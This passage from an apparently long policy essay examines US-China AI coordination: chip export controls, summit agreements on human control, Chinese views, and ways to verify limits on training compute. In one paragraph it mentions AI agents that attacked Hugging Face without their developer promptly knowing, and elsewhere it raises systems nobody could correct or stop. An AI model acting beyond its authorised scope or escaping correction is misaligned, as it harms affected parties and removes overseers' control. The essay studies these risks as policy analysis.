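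These payoffs apply only if a state wants security rather than supremacy. If a government values winning above mutual restraint, it faces a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever its rival does. A government that says "Whoever wins AI wins" sounds more like that kind, though politicians often talk this way before a negotiation.

The argument also leaves out ordinary military competition. Better drones could be a serious but not decisive advantage, and nobody would start a nuclear war to prevent them. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, and argue for a narrower agreement on superintelligence.

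### Talking while withholding chips

In his November essay, Amodei describes his third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Shultz (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei would not sell China AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would crack down on Chinese companies that train models on American models' output without permission.

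The two policies fit together in one respect. Anthropic credits export controls with protecting the democracies' lead in computing power, and a longer lead gives American companies more time to spend on safety. (It also protects Anthropic from competitors.)

Permanent chip controls would make a pacing deal less attractive to China. If both countries halved their pace, a Chinese developer six months behind the American leader would need a year to reach the leader's current level. With permanent chip controls as well, China would be agreeing to stay behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The United States should therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get limits that bind both sides.

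A threat of this kind works only if China can avoid the penalty by agreeing. Controls that stay the same whatever China does give it no reason to sign. China might still sign because it fears losing control of its own systems, so Amodei's two aims are not contradictory. But his approach relies on that fear alone, and he could make the controls more effective as leverage by offering to relax some of them in exchange for limits that inspectors can verify.

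The United States has not consistently restricted chip sales to China anyway. The Trump administration lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026, subject to a 25% export tax, although no sales had been completed by the spring, according to The Washington Times. The think tank CNAS (2025) had objected that such sales contradicted the administration's goal of staying ahead. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States then tightened its chip restrictions just before the November summit. The administration has shown that it will loosen the controls in exchange for revenue, but so far it has not traded them for limits on AI.

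### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. This was the two countries' only agreement on human control before 2026, and China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) starts from that precedent.

Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" during his visit to Washington in September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). The two governments still agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence".

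If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank, American officials could use an incident channel to tell Beijing that a test had gone wrong before anyone mistook the break-in for an attack by the US government. But each side would have to know what its own companies' agents were doing, and OpenAI took days to find out what its agents had done. The channel also would not slow development.

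Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance. Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but not exactly what the word means. Any agreement to limit it would have to define it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the two leaders remained far apart on rules.

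Bessent described the most specific result to CNBC on 20 November, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

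Even a detailed agreement on military decisions would cover only part of the problem, because a person could approve every missile strike while both countries built systems that nobody could correct or stop. Being "involved" is also a weak standard, since an officer who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour is involved in all of them. Neither government has announced a limit on the pace of development.

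### Views from China

Chinese officials support human control much more readily than they support slowing development. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer attributes this partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy, and thinks the position may change if Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. Amodei's language probably doesn't help. A letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), calls it unrealistic to label China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate.

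Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That limit would apply directly to automated AI research.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, described the pressure to race in a blog post that spread widely in September 2026. He expected AI to match his skill within a year, but thought that if he delayed his company's work, others would carry on. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates the post, in which Liu also says he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI openly and cheaply. Executives in San Francisco give much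 the same reason for racing, with the countries reversed. One post can't show how common this view is in China, but it suggests that an American promise of restraint would need proof as much as a Chinese one.

### Checking what the other country does

Neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators work inside its AI companies, so most verification proposals begin with hardware. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be extremely hard to hide. They would combine several verification methods so that each makes up for gaps in the others. Singer is more cautious and calls the science of verification "nascent".

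**Counting and locating chips.** Few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start from production records and follow each chip to a building. A chip could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip answers with a signature that only it can produce. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives after $t$ seconds means the chip is at a distance of at most

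$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away.

This method misses chips that never entered the records. Feith (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that recent smuggling cases suggested "vast quantities" of advanced American AI technology had reached China. It also misses chips that China makes itself, unless China opens its factories to inspectors. Export controls widen both gaps by encouraging smuggling and domestic production. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't tell inspectors what it is computing.

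**Monitoring large data centres.** An AI chip uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so 100,000 chips need about 150 megawatts. Satellite images can show a data centre of that size being built, along with its power lines and cooling equipment, without anyone entering the country. The images can't easily show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer might also divide the work among ten ordinary-looking sites of 15 megawatts each. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that spreading training over many sites would make control harder.

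To let inspectors verify a training run, a developer could save a copy of its model at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training and check that they arrive at the next saved copy. If 5% of the intervals were falsified, 60 random checks would find at least one with a probability of $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. But inspectors can repeat only the runs that a developer declares, and they need its code and data, which few developers would show to a foreign government.

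Inspections between states, like those between companies, can reveal more than whether the other side is complying. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider this a main reason arms control is rare. Inspections reveal the least extra information when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and plays little part in the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions.

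Joint pacing by the United States and China was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. The developers closest to superintelligence in 2026 also sell AI to more than a billion people and supply the US government, often with the same models and data centres. Pacing would restrict this general-purpose work long before anyone started a separate superintelligence project, so inspectors would see much commercial and military information.

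Better algorithms are the largest gap in all three methods. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every $m$ months, a fixed limit on computing power allows effective computing power to grow over $t$ months by a factor of

$$2^{t/m}.$$

If algorithms become eight times more efficient in two years ($m = 8$), negotiators would have to lower a limit of 100,000 chips to 12,500 over that period to hold capability steady, and the smaller runs would be easier to hide. Inspectors could measure the improvement by testing the finished model, for example with Pachocki's perplexity score, but only if they had access to it. Scher's evidence on algorithmic innovations suggests that the research behind such improvements may need only a few chips.

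The United States and China could therefore verify compliance with a cap on the size of training runs reasonably well, at least for some years. They have no comparable way to verify a limit on the pace of AI research, the kind of limit Amodei wants American companies to accept.

### Missiles and microbes

Nuclear arms control began with things that were easy to count. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range missiles relied on satellites to count silos and submarines. Inspectors began monitoring the other side's missile factories only under a treaty signed in 1987. A large data centre is about as visible as a missile silo, but new ideas in AI research can make the same data centre eight times as powerful in two years without changing how it looks from above.

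Biological weapons are a more worrying comparison. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but did not provide for inspections. It then secretly built an enormous programme in laboratories that could pass for civilian ones. AI research is more like those laboratories than like a missile field, because it can also pass for civilian work. The Soviet case also counts against Katzke and Futerman's suggestion that rational states might need little verification once they understand the danger.

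Negotiating limits may also take too long. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, but they took almost ten years to reach their first agreement limiting long-range missiles. The United States and China now have plans for something like the hotline, but Amodei estimated that agents were months away from becoming much more dangerous.

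The United States and China may not agree that the Cold War is a good model. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a conversation in Beijing in which its author mentioned how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the Chinese counterpart replied. Anyone who draws that lesson will want to know how an agreement would affect China's position, as well as whether it would make AI safer.
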